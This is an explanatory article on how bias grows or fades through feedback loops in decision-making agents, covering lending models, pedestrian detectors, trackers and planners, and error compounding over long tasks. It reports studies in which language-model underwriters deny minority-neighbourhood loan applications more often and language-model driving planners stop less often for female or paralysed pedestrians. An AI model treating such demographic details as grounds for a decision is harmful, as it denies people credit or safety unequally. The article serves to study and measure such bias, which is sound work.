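# How bias spreads through feedback loops in agents that make repeated decisions

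## What the loop is and what counts as bias in it

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out, so that its actions affect what it observes later. Examples include driving systems, programs that decide where police patrols go, recommenders that pick the next video, and models that approve or refuse loans. In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses the actions, often using tools and a memory of past steps. All of these systems can contain feedback loops, in which a system's decisions change its own later inputs, data or model.

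Bias here means a systematic difference between groups of people, either in the errors a system makes about them or in the outcomes it produces for them. The disparity is the measured size of that difference, such as a ten-point gap in approval rates. When a system acts repeatedly, the disparity can grow from round to round (the loop amplifies it), stay the same (the loop perpetuates it) or shrink (the loop damps it).

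### One round of a lending agent

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop in automated decisions such as lending as a chain of functions. Suppose a man applies for a loan. Nobody can see his real ability to repay, θ, so the lender uses a set of features x in its place, such as his income, debts and credit score. A model uses x to predict his chance of repayment, say 78%. A decision rule compares that prediction with a threshold, say 80%, and the lender refuses the loan. The model and the decision rule together make up the agent's policy, which determines what action it takes given what it observes.

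If the prediction had been 82%, the lender would have made the loan and later observed the outcome y, either repayment or default. It would then have added the pair (x, y) to its data and retrained the model before the next applicants arrived. After a refusal, the lender has no y to add. This is called selective feedback.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a simulation tool for studying fairness over time, describes one way the refusal can still affect the applicant. He may try other lenders, and each application can trigger a credit check that lowers his score. He then comes back with a worse x although his θ has not changed.

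### Unequal errors and unequal outcomes

People use the word "bias" for two different findings about a lender like this one, and the evidence for each looks different.

Unequal error means that the system is wrong more often, or by more, about one group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to property and demographic records and checked how well a widely used credit score predicted later default. The score's area under the curve, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, was 7 to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely helped, because much of the problem was in the records. These applicants more often had thin files, with few loans or few years of history. Even when scores are not too low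 on average, noise in them makes it harder for a lender to tell good borrowers from bad, so it turns away some good ones. Blattner and Nelson estimate, from an economic model of lenders and not a trial, that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

Unequal outcome means that one group receives fewer favourable decisions, whatever the reason. Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, examined more than 30 million US applications for home purchase loans from 2018 to 2024. Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than White applicants after adjusting for the lender and the applicant's finances. The records cover applications but not repayment, so they cannot show how much of that gap is due to mistakes.

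Language models used as underwriters can produce outcome gaps of their own. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small open models 8,373 real applications, each in two versions with identical finances. One version described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where minority residents were concentrated, and the other described a mostly White area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the mostly White-area versions. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but it tended to attach more reasons to its denials of the minority-area versions. That could matter in a later round, since the reasons tell an applicant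 what to fix before reapplying. A real lender had already denied every application in the test, so the denial rates are a poor guide to rates in an ordinary pool of applicants. The gaps are more informative because both versions in each pair describe the same borrower.

The legal and technical literature has names for the two senses. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, calls unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment" and unequal shares of favourable decisions "disparate impact". Disparate impact is also a legal concept, but in April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the change, according to a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement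 Standards* (2026).

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Two measures recur throughout research on these systems. Write D = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | group A) = P(D = 1 | group B)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

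P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

Few systems meet either target exactly, so an auditor reports the gap between the two sides and accepts it if it is below a small tolerance.

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. The lender can use either of two rules.

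| Rule | Group | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would default | Approval rate | Approval rate among repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% | 90% |
| First | B | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55% | 90% |
| Second | A | 60 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 64% | 75% |
| Second | B | 45 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 64% | 90% |

The first rule satisfies equal opportunity but misses demographic parity by 21 points. The second satisfies demographic parity by refusing twelve more good borrowers in group A and lending to nine more people in group B who will default. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the approval rates match, which can easily happen when the lender has little data on the second group. They also object that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever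 repayment rates differ between groups. A lender who foresaw every default would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B, missing parity by 30 points.

Equal opportunity avoids both objections, but it needs labels for the correct outcome, whereas demographic parity needs only the decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that these labels are difficult or even impossible to collect. The lender in the table does not have the third column. Under the first rule, it sees 76 loans to group A, 72 of which are repaid, but it cannot know that eight of the 24 people it refused would also have repaid. The labels may also result from earlier unfairness. If group B repays less often because its members have had worse access to credit, a rule can satisfy equal opportunity perfectly without correcting for that history.

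### Open loops, closed loops and five ways to close one

Engineers call a system closed-loop if its output feeds back into it, and open-loop if it doesn't. Most fairness tests treat a lender as open-loop. They take a fixed set of applicants, run the model once and compute the gap between groups. Retraining alone does not close the loop. If a lender could learn the outcome for every applicant, whatever it had decided, its decisions would not affect its training data, and Pagan and colleagues would class this part of the system as an open loop with memory.

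They sort closed loops into five kinds, according to which link in the chain the decision changes, and note that lending can contain all five at once.

- In a sampling loop, the decision changes who turns up. A group with many refusals may stop applying, and in the extreme it disappears from the pool.
- In an individual loop, the decision changes the person. A loan that pays for a work van can raise the borrower's real ability to repay the next one.
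- In a feature loop, the decision changes the recorded features and leaves the person as before. A borrower who repays gains a higher credit score.
- In an outcome loop, the decision changes the result that the model was trying to predict. A lender that judges someone risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.
- In a model loop, the decision changes the training data. Only people who received loans supply new examples of repayment and default.

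The classification is useful because different loops affect different kinds of bias. Sampling and model loops affect representation bias, a mismatch between the people in the data and the population. Individual loops affect historical bias, where the data describe people accurately but past treatment has made the groups unequal. Feature and outcome loops affect measurement bias, where the recorded x or y is a worse stand-in for the real trait in one group than in another. Blattner and Nelson describe a case that involves several of these. Unequal access to credit today leaves some groups with thinner credit records later, which makes the next round of scores less precise. They call this persistence "credit score hysteresis".

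Pagan and colleagues then simulated each loop on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a model decides whether to recommend an item and retrains after every round. In the sampling loop, average interest in the item, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. Group 2 shrank from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed near that level. In the individual loop, recommendations shifted people's interests and drove the two groups toward opposite extremes. In the outcome loop, a recommendation changed the chance of a click, and an initially unbiased model came to overestimate group 1's interest by about 0.2 and underestimate group 2's by the same amount. In the model loop, predictions for group 2 stayed poor long after those for group 1 had become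 accurate.

A feedback loop can also remove a bias, as the feature loop did. Both groups had the same true interest, but the platform's initial records understated group 2's by 0.2. As new clicks came in, the records became more accurate, and after 50,000 steps the measurement bias was gone. This result depends on the new observations being accurate for both groups, as they were in the simulation. A refused borrower whose score drops with every credit check is also in a feature loop, but his record becomes less accurate.

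### When a disparity grows, settles or fades

A short recurrence captures much of this behaviour. It is a simplification for the purpose of explanation, and none of the works above proposes it:

d(t+1) = g·d(t) + b

Here d(t) is the disparity in round t, such as the gap in approval rates in percentage points. The loop gain g is the share of this round's disparity that carries over into the next, and b is the new disparity that each round adds regardless of earlier rounds, perhaps because the credit score is noisier for one group. We assume g and b are constant, with g ≥ 0 and b > 0.

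If the disparity ever stops moving, its value d* must satisfy d* = g·d* + b, which gives

d* = b/(1−g)

Subtracting this from the recurrence leaves d(t+1) − d* = g·(d(t) − d*), so each round multiplies the distance from the resting point d* by g. When g is below 1, that distance shrinks toward zero, and the disparity settles at b/(1−g) from any starting point.

With g = 0.9 and b = 1, the resting point is 1/0.1 = 10. A lender that starts with no disparity has a gap of 1 point after one round, 1.9 after two, 2.71 after three, about 6.5 after ten and about 9 after twenty-two. An auditor who looked at only one round would find 1 point of new disparity, a tenth of what the loop eventually produces. The loop shrinks gaps larger than 10 points, so if the same lender starts at 20, its gap falls to 19, then 18.1, and continues down toward 10.

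The resting point is very sensitive to g when g is close to 1. With b still at 1, a gain of 0.5 gives a final gap of 2, and a gain of 0.99 gives 100. When g is 1 or more, the equation puts no limit on the gap. At g = 1, none of the earlier gap fades, so a gap that starts at zero reaches 10 points after ten rounds and 50 after fifty. Above 1, the growth compounds, and a gain of 1.1 produces a gap of about 16 points after ten rounds and 57 after twenty.

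Real disparities have an upper limit, since a gap in approval rates cannot exceed 100 percentage points. Pagan and colleagues point out that such limits can stabilise a loop that would otherwise grow without bound, and most of their simulated loops settled. The gain of a real loop also changes over time, and several loops may act on the same people at once.

Even so, the two terms help to distinguish cases that the phrase "feedback amplifies bias" treats as the same. The feature loop in the simulation behaves like a system with g below 1 and b equal to zero: it inherits a bias, adds nothing to it, and the bias dies out. The sampling loop began with the groups almost equal in number, so there was hardly any imbalance to amplify. The loop itself created the shortage of group 2 users by repeatedly producing new disparity from the difference in interests. In a system like that, resetting the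 gap to zero once does not change the resting point. This is consistent with the warning in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) that one-time fixes may fail while the feedback continues.

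## How unequal perception errors reach an agent's plan

An agent that relies on cameras can detect people in one group less reliably than people in another. This difference can contribute to b, the new disparity in each round of the recurrence above. How much of it turns into unequal treatment depends on the planner, which chooses an action from the perceived scene. For example, a car that fails to detect a child may hit her if she is in its path, but the failure has no effect if she is on the pavement behind the car.

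### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A pedestrian detector takes a street image and returns a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, compared the boxes from eight detectors with boxes that human annotators drew. They counted a pedestrian as detected if the two boxes overlapped by more than half of the total area they covered, and as missed otherwise. The miss rate includes only real pedestrians, so the difference between two groups' miss rates is the equal opportunity gap defined earlier, with detection in place of loan approval.

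The test used 8,311 images of European and US streets. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The reported "20.14% higher" miss rate for children is a difference in percentage points; in relative terms, the rate was 85% higher. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, even though the labels covered only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed.

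A more accurate detector can have a larger gap between adults and children. Faster R-CNN, one of the best in the test, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a fivefold difference. CSP, one of the worst, missed 37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children. Switching from CSP to Faster R-CNN would make both groups safer, but the gap between them would grow from 13 to 21 percentage points.

The overall gender gap was only 1.19 points and not statistically significant. It was larger in images taken after dark, as the average miss rates show:

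| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

At night, six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. The night figure for children is less precise than the others because the main set of night images contained only 68 labelled children.

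Body size probably explains much of the age gap. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to occupy small boxes in the image. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested a different detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they could change the pedestrian and keep the same town and weather. The detector was worse at detecting small bodies than large ones. Among its correct detections, its confidence was lower for small bodies than for large ones when they were far from the car, but not when they were close. Fog narrowed the gap between body sizes, but only because the detector became worse at finding everyone.

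A pedestrian's pose also affects whether a detector finds them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Annotators had marked each person's joints, so the researchers could calculate how people were standing and which parts of them were hidden. The detectors were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, held their arms straight or stood side-on to the car. Hidden hips, knees and ankles reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body. The side-view result is worrying because a person seen from the side is often crossing the road.

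The number of misses also depends on how confident a detector must be before the rest of the system uses its output. ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when Khoshkdahan and colleagues accepted every detection, and 44% when they kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.5. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector in their test, the same change raised the miss rate from 1.2% to 8.1%. Raising the confidence threshold will therefore remove more correct detections from a group that the detector recognises with low confidence.

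### Why results on skin tone conflict

Li and colleagues found that detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians slightly more often than darker-skinned ones, by an average of 0.44 points. That average combines gaps in opposite directions. All four general-purpose object detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, three of them significantly, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but none of those differences was significant.

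According to Pathiraja and colleagues, the earlier *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found the opposite of the average result, with a higher rate of correct predictions for light-skinned people. Pathiraja and colleagues also cite an earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper as finding that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often.

The conflict with Wilson's group is more likely due to the choice of detectors than to location. Wilson's group tested two general-purpose detectors, and the newer results show that the direction of the gap can change from one type of detector to another. Location is an unlikely explanation because both teams used the Berkeley Driving dataset of US street images. The measures may also differ. False alarms reduce the share of predictions that are correct but do not affect a miss rate.

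The selection of images can reverse which skin tones a single detector performs better on. Pathiraja and colleagues ran DETR, a transformer-based detector, on a dataset in which annotators had rated the skin tones of 50,000 people on a ten-step scale. On the full dataset, DETR performed best for the lightest tone and worst for the darkest. On a random sample of 1,000 images per tone, it still detected lighter-skinned people better, but its confidence did not clearly differ. When the researchers kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR performed better for darker-skinned people on every measure except its confidence in correct detections. They suggest that the mix of people in a scene affects how the detector distributes its boxes and confidence among them.

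Skin tone made little difference in their simulator, but that is weak evidence because they had only one pedestrian model for each tone, with little skin visible apart from the face and hands. The studies do not support a general claim about which skin tones detectors miss more. The evidence about children is much more consistent. Besides the two tests above, Pathiraja and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brandao, which found that an older generation of detectors also missed children at a higher rate.

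### When an error changes the plan

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, provide a way to calculate which perception errors matter to a driving system. They treat planning as a choice of the action with the highest expected utility. If S is the state of the world and U(S, a) is the value of taking action a in that state, the planner chooses

a* = argmax over a of E[U(S, a)]

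The planner does not know S. It computes the expectation from a probability distribution that perception supplies, which may differ from the true one.

The paper's example is a car 2 metres wide driving along the middle of a road 6 metres wide, with a traffic cone ahead. The cone's position across the road, x, is measured in metres from the centre, so the car will hit the cone if x is between −1 and 1. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 if it doesn't, while braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is. The cone is actually between −3 and −2, with every position equally likely, but perception places it between −1 and 0.

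| Position of the cone | Utility of driving on | Utility of braking | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: −3 to −2 | 0 | −5 | Drive on |
| Perceived: −1 to 0 | −10 | −5 | Brake |

The advantage of driving on over braking is 5 at the true position and −5 at the perceived one. The error lowers this advantage by 10 and changes the plan from driving on to braking.

Now suppose perception had placed the cone between 2 and 3, on the opposite side of the road. The error would be 5 metres instead of 2, but the advantage of driving on would still be 5, so the plan would stay the same. The size of an error is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on driving.

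Li and Yang make this precise by splitting every error into two parts. Let e(x) be the perceived probability density minus the true one. In the table's example, e is 1 between −1 and 0, −1 between −3 and −2, and zero elsewhere. Let ΔU(x) be the utility of driving on minus the utility of braking, which is −5 for a cone in the car's path and 5 for a cone anywhere else on the road. The change in the advantage is the integral of their product:

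∫ e·ΔU dx = (1)(−5) + (−1)(5) = −10

The planning-critical error is the part of e that is proportional to ΔU:

e_critical = (∫ e·ΔU dx / ∫ ΔU² dx) · ΔU = (−10/150) · ΔU

Here e_critical equals 1/3 across the car's path and −1/3 across the rest of the road. The remainder, e − e_critical, is the planning-invariant error. Its product with ΔU integrates to zero, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the two actions. If we measure each error by the integral of its square, the whole error has size 2 and the critical part has size 2/3. Two thirds of the error is therefore irrelevant to the plan, but the remaining third is enough to make the car brake unnecessarily. In the second case, with the cone on the opposite side, the entire error is planning-invariant.

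A planning-critical error can also push the planner toward the right action. For example, if a cone might be partly outside the car's path but perception places it in the middle, the error raises the planner's confidence in braking.

For pedestrians, the more dangerous error is the reverse of the one in the table. The person is in the path, but perception places them elsewhere or misses them. A collision should then have a far lower utility than −10. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone is in the path. If a collision has a utility of −10, driving on has an expected utility of −3, which is better than −5 for braking. If a collision has a utility of −1,000, the expected utility of driving on is −300, and the planner brakes. But if a confidence threshold has already removed the uncertain detection, the planner's input shows an empty road, and it drives on no matter how low the utility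 of a collision is.

The effect of missing an obstacle can depend on how far away it is. Li and Yang tested a car travelling at 14 metres per second that needed about 30 metres to stop. Their measure ranked a missed obstacle at 30 metres as worse than one at 20 or 25 metres, because the car would have hit the nearer obstacles even if it had detected them, but would have had just enough room to stop for the one at 30 metres. This matters for the age gap because the simulator results suggest that small bodies are at the greatest disadvantage far from the car, where there is still time to brake.

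The measure also shows that improving a detector does not always improve driving. As Li and Yang trained a detector over 15 passes through its data, a standard detection score tended to rise throughout, but their planning measure hardly improved after the seventh pass. When the measure and another metric differed on which of two scenes contained the worse error, ten human drivers agreed with the measure in 61 to 82% of comparisons, depending on the other metric. An auditor could calculate planning-critical error separately for scenes with a child in the car's path and scenes with an adult, but Li and Yang did not compare groups of people.

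### How a tracker can widen the gap

A tracker usually runs between the detector and the planner, linking detections of the same moving object across successive video frames. Many trackers ignore an object until they have several detections of it, because a single detection may be a false alarm. This requirement can increase a difference between groups.

A hypothetical tracker confirms a pedestrian after three detections in a row. The detector finds a person from group A in 80% of frames and a person from group B in 60%. If the frames are independent, the chance of confirmation in the first three frames is 0.8³ = 51.2% for group A and 0.6³ = 21.6% for group B. Requiring three detections widens the gap from 20 percentage points to almost 30, and group A's chance goes from a third higher than group B's to more than twice as high.

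Successive frames are rarely independent. For example, a person behind a parked car is hard to detect in each one. In the extreme case, the detector either finds someone in every frame or misses them in every frame, so the chance of confirmation equals the chance of detection in one frame. An intermediate case assumes that detection results match across frames half the time and are independent the other half.

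| Relation between frames | Group A confirmed in three frames | Group B confirmed in three frames | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 21.6% | 29.6 points |
| Identical half the time | 65.6% | 40.8% | 24.8 points |
| Always identical | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Correlation makes the gap smaller in the first three frames but makes it last longer. With independent frames, the tracker eventually confirms almost everyone, taking an average of 4.8 frames for group A and 9.1 for group B. At ten frames per second, group B's extra delay is 0.43 seconds, during which a car at 14 metres per second travels 6 metres. After three seconds, the tracker has confirmed about 98% of group B. With identical frames, 40% of group B remains unconfirmed for as long as the conditions stay the same.

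The confirmation rule also has a large effect. If the tracker required detections in any two of three independent frames, it would confirm 89.6% of group A and 64.8% of group B. If it required only one, it would confirm 99.2% and 93.6%, which would narrow the gap from 24.8 points to 5.6 with the same detector. But the looser rule would also produce more false alarms, and a car that brakes for people who aren't there is dangerous too.

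### Testing planners with imperfect perception

For a simple planner, it is possible to map where a missed person would matter. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, do this by placing a hypothetical object at many different positions and checking whether the planner's action changes. If π(S) is the action for a perceived scene S, the sensitive positions are

Z(S) = {x : π(S with an added object at x) ≠ π(S)}

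Their main planner calculates the deceleration needed to stop before each object in the car's path and acts on the largest value. The car keeps going if that value is below 1 metre per second squared, slows if it is at least 1 but below 3.5, and brakes hard if it is 3.5 or more. For a stationary pedestrian at distance d and a car at speed v, the required deceleration is about v²/(2d), ignoring reaction time and safety margins. At 14 metres per second, stopping for a person 25 metres ahead requires 3.9, so if the car fails to detect them, it does not brake hard when it should. At 5 metres per second, stopping requires only 0.5, so the car would keep going even if it detected the person, and it has more chances to detect them before it needs to slow down.

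The effect of a miss also depends on what else the car has detected, because the most urgent object determines the car's action. If the car is already braking hard for an adult, missing a child beside that adult does not change its action, but if it misses a child who is crossing alone, it may not brake. The same gap in miss rates could therefore produce very different gaps in braking on different streets.

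Many perception errors don't change the agent's action. When Pham and colleagues reduced street images to 320 pixels wide, the planner chose the same action as with 960-pixel images in 79 to 93% of frames, depending on the dataset. However, most frames required no braking, so high agreement was easy to achieve. The team then used the map of sensitive positions to decide which parts of each image to examine in more detail. This recovered 41 to 75% of the missed objects that should have made the car brake, but only 24 to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists among them. Processing the whole image at 512 pixels recovered 0 to 21% of the pedestrians and cyclists.

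*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much perception error a complete driving system can tolerate. The researchers took 100 simulated drives that the open-source system Pylot had completed normally and randomly enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes around the objects it detected. About 3% of the drives failed, for example in a collision, when the distortions were up to 10%. The failure rate rose to 6% with distortions of up to 20%, and to 19% with distortions of up to 50%. The system was less tolerant of errors later in the process, and 45% of the drives failed when the researchers instead altered the predicted paths of other road users by up to 1 metre. They did not remove any boxes, so the results do not show what happens when the system misses a person completely.

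Real detectors do not make random errors of this kind. They may misjudge the distance of a whole row of parked cars, or report one vehicle twice. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to imitate the errors of three modern detectors and used it to test a planner that had learned from human driving. With the detectors' actual output, the planned path hit another object in 3.2–3.4% of scenes. When the researchers searched for the most harmful errors that each detector could plausibly make, the collision rate rose to 5.9–6.3%. These errors were no larger than the ones the real detector made, but they caused the planner to accelerate or brake at the wrong moment. Two groups could therefore face different risks even if the perception errors affecting them were the same size on average.

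That test was open-loop, meaning the researchers checked each planned path for collisions but no car drove it. Pham and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, where braking too late affects later steps and errors can build up. Using 320-pixel images, the car missed 0.44 necessary braking episodes per drive and had a preventable collision in 1.5% of drives. With the method that examined sensitive positions in more detail, the figures were 0.28 and 0.4%. The collision rates correspond to about seven and two drives out of 465, so the difference in missed braking is stronger evidence.

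None of these planner tests compares groups of people, and the detector studies do not include a planner. No published study appears to follow a measured difference in detection between demographic groups through to braking or collisions. Pathiraja and colleagues list the effect on vehicle control as future work. An experiment could test this by running the same simulated crossing many times with a child and with an adult, using a real detector, and counting the collisions. Until then, a 20-point gap in miss rates is evidence of unequal perception, but the resulting difference in injuries is unknown. It could be small if most misses are brief or far from the car's path, or large if they affect children who cross alone in front of fast traffic.

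### Language models that decide whether to stop

In an agent that uses a language model as its planner, perception can cause unequal treatment even when it detects everyone. The scene description that the model receives may include details about a person that should not affect the decision.

Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, using 3,157 written traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a personal characteristic to each scene, such as gender, age or disability, and left the rest of the text unchanged. Qwen-3, a small open model, decided to stop in 92% of scenes that did not mention gender, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was female. It decided to stop in 10% of scenes with a paralysed pedestrian. In Li and Yang's terms, the model treated a detail that should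 be planning-invariant as planning-critical.

The effect varied greatly between models. Llama-3.1 stopped in at least 99.6% of scenes for every disability category except paralysed pedestrians, for whom it stopped in 95%. GPT-4o stopped almost every time, and some of the statistically significant differences were only about half a percentage point. All of these models are now old, and most were small enough to run inside a car, so we cannot tell from these results how the best current models would behave.

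The researchers also tested models that take images directly. Because photographs that are identical except for the pedestrian are hard to find, they first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car needed to stop for the person to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and what demographic group the pedestrian probably belonged to. The models often answered that the car should not stop, even though they had already answered that it needed to. Qwen-2.5-VL answered that the car should stop for 7% of people it classified as having fair skin and for none of those it classified as having dark skin. For Qwen-3-VL, the rates were 35% for people it classified as female and 28% for those it classified as male.

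These image results are weaker evidence than the text results because the model guessed the groups itself and the scenes may differ in other ways. In both tests, the models answered questions about fixed scenes and did not control a moving car. Yoldas and colleagues point out that unequal stopping could still affect safety, because people who wait longer may take more risks when they cross. They cite a US study of human drivers in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than White pedestrians. People may also stop using a system that serves them badly, which would change the data it receives later.

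A car's perception system could introduce these irrelevant details unprompted. To create the written scenes, the researchers had a vision model describe 3,346 photographs, and it mentioned the pedestrian's gender in 258 descriptions although the instructions did not ask for it. The researchers removed those words by hand before the test. A car could filter them out automatically before the description reached the planner. Yoldas and colleagues consider this a realistic correction, since most models stopped more often when they had no demographic information. Mistral, however, stopped slightly less often when the description left out gender.

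## How errors build up over steps and between agents

A self-driving car that brakes too late for a pedestrian faces a harder decision next, because it is closer to the pedestrian and still moving fast. Most agents make long runs of decisions, and each decision affects the situation the agent faces next. A compounding error is one that puts an agent in situations where further errors are more likely. Compounding can widen the difference between two groups within a single task, before any retraining.

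### Drifting off course and getting back

The standard analysis of compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell published it in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) built on it.

Suppose a program learns to steer by copying a human driver. In the situations the human encountered, the program chooses the wrong action with an average probability of ε. The human kept the car in its lane, so the training data contain almost no examples of what to do outside it. One wrong action can take the car out of its lane, where the program's error rate may be much higher than ε.

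Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell's bound is

cost of agent ≤ cost of expert + εT²

For T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can reach 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, half the maximum of 50. It reaches 25 when all the errors fall at the start. Because ε is an average over the steps, the program could have a 50% chance of a mistake on the first step and no chance of one later. If it never recovers from that mistake, it incurs a cost of 1 on each of the 50 steps, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 50 = 25.

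Errors that are equally likely at every step do less damage, because many of them come late. If the program has a 1% chance of leaving its course at each step and never returns, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Adding this up over 50 steps gives an average of 10.9 steps off course.

Ross and colleagues also give a bound for agents that can recover. In this one, ε is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

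cost of agent ≤ cost of expert + uεT

If a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, u is 1 and the extra cost is at most 0.5 instead of 25. If each mistake takes five steps to repair, the extra cost is at most 2.5. Their training method, DAgger, is meant to bring an agent closer to this kind of quick recovery. The program drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the program reached, and these answers are added to the training data.

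Quadratic growth in error is a worst case, and copying an expert does not always lead to it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses agents trained with log loss, which heavily penalises giving a very low probability to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert and a fixed set of candidate policies, it bounds the difference between the agent's whole runs and the expert's. The bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows and does not contain T, the number of steps.

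### Two groups over fifty steps

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that handles people's cases. For example, an agent might process a benefit claim in 50 steps, opening documents, copying figures and checking them against rules. It might make an error on 1% of steps for group A and 2% for group B, perhaps because group B's documents come in formats that were rare in the agent's training data.

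| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 50 faultless steps, (1−ε)^50 | 60.5% | 36.4% |
| Average number of bad steps, immediate recovery | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average number of bad steps, no recovery | 10.9 | 18.8 |
| Worst case, εT² | 25 | 50 |

A difference of one percentage point in the error rate per step becomes a difference of 24 points in the chance of a claim with no errors. How much this harms group B depends on how quickly the agent recovers from errors. If it corrects each error at once, the groups differ by an average of half a wrong step per claim, and if it never recovers, they differ by about eight. In the worst case, every step of group B's claims is wrong. This is the highest the bound can go, because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives it as the smaller of T and εT², where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate per step.

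Another way to compare the groups is by the task length at which the chance of a faultless run drops to one half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this length as ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. It is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 34 at 98%.

These calculations assume that the error rate stays the same throughout a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant failure rate as a baseline for AI agents but called the evidence only suggestive. Later analyses found that failure rates seemed to fall as a task went on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual data, success rates on tasks of different lengths, cannot settle whether they really do. Suppose half of all claims have no chance of error and the other half have a 2% chance at each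 step. The average error rate starts at 1%, but after 50 steps 68% of claims are free of errors, compared with 60.5% if every claim had a constant 1% rate. The error rate appears to fall only because the claims that are still free of errors at later steps, such as step 40, are mostly the easy ones.

In all four of Zhao's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same opening steps. The longer prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. An auditor who measures a group's error rate on short tasks may therefore underestimate it on long ones.

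### Agents that can see their own mistakes

An LLM agent usually keeps a record of its earlier steps in its context, the text the model reads before choosing its next action. If that record contains mistakes, the model may make more like them.

Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common words to numbers. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even when it started from a wrong total. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, even for larger models. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct record but less accurate when it contained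 errors, so the record's length alone does not explain their decline.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. Deleting older turns from the context helped models that did not reason first.

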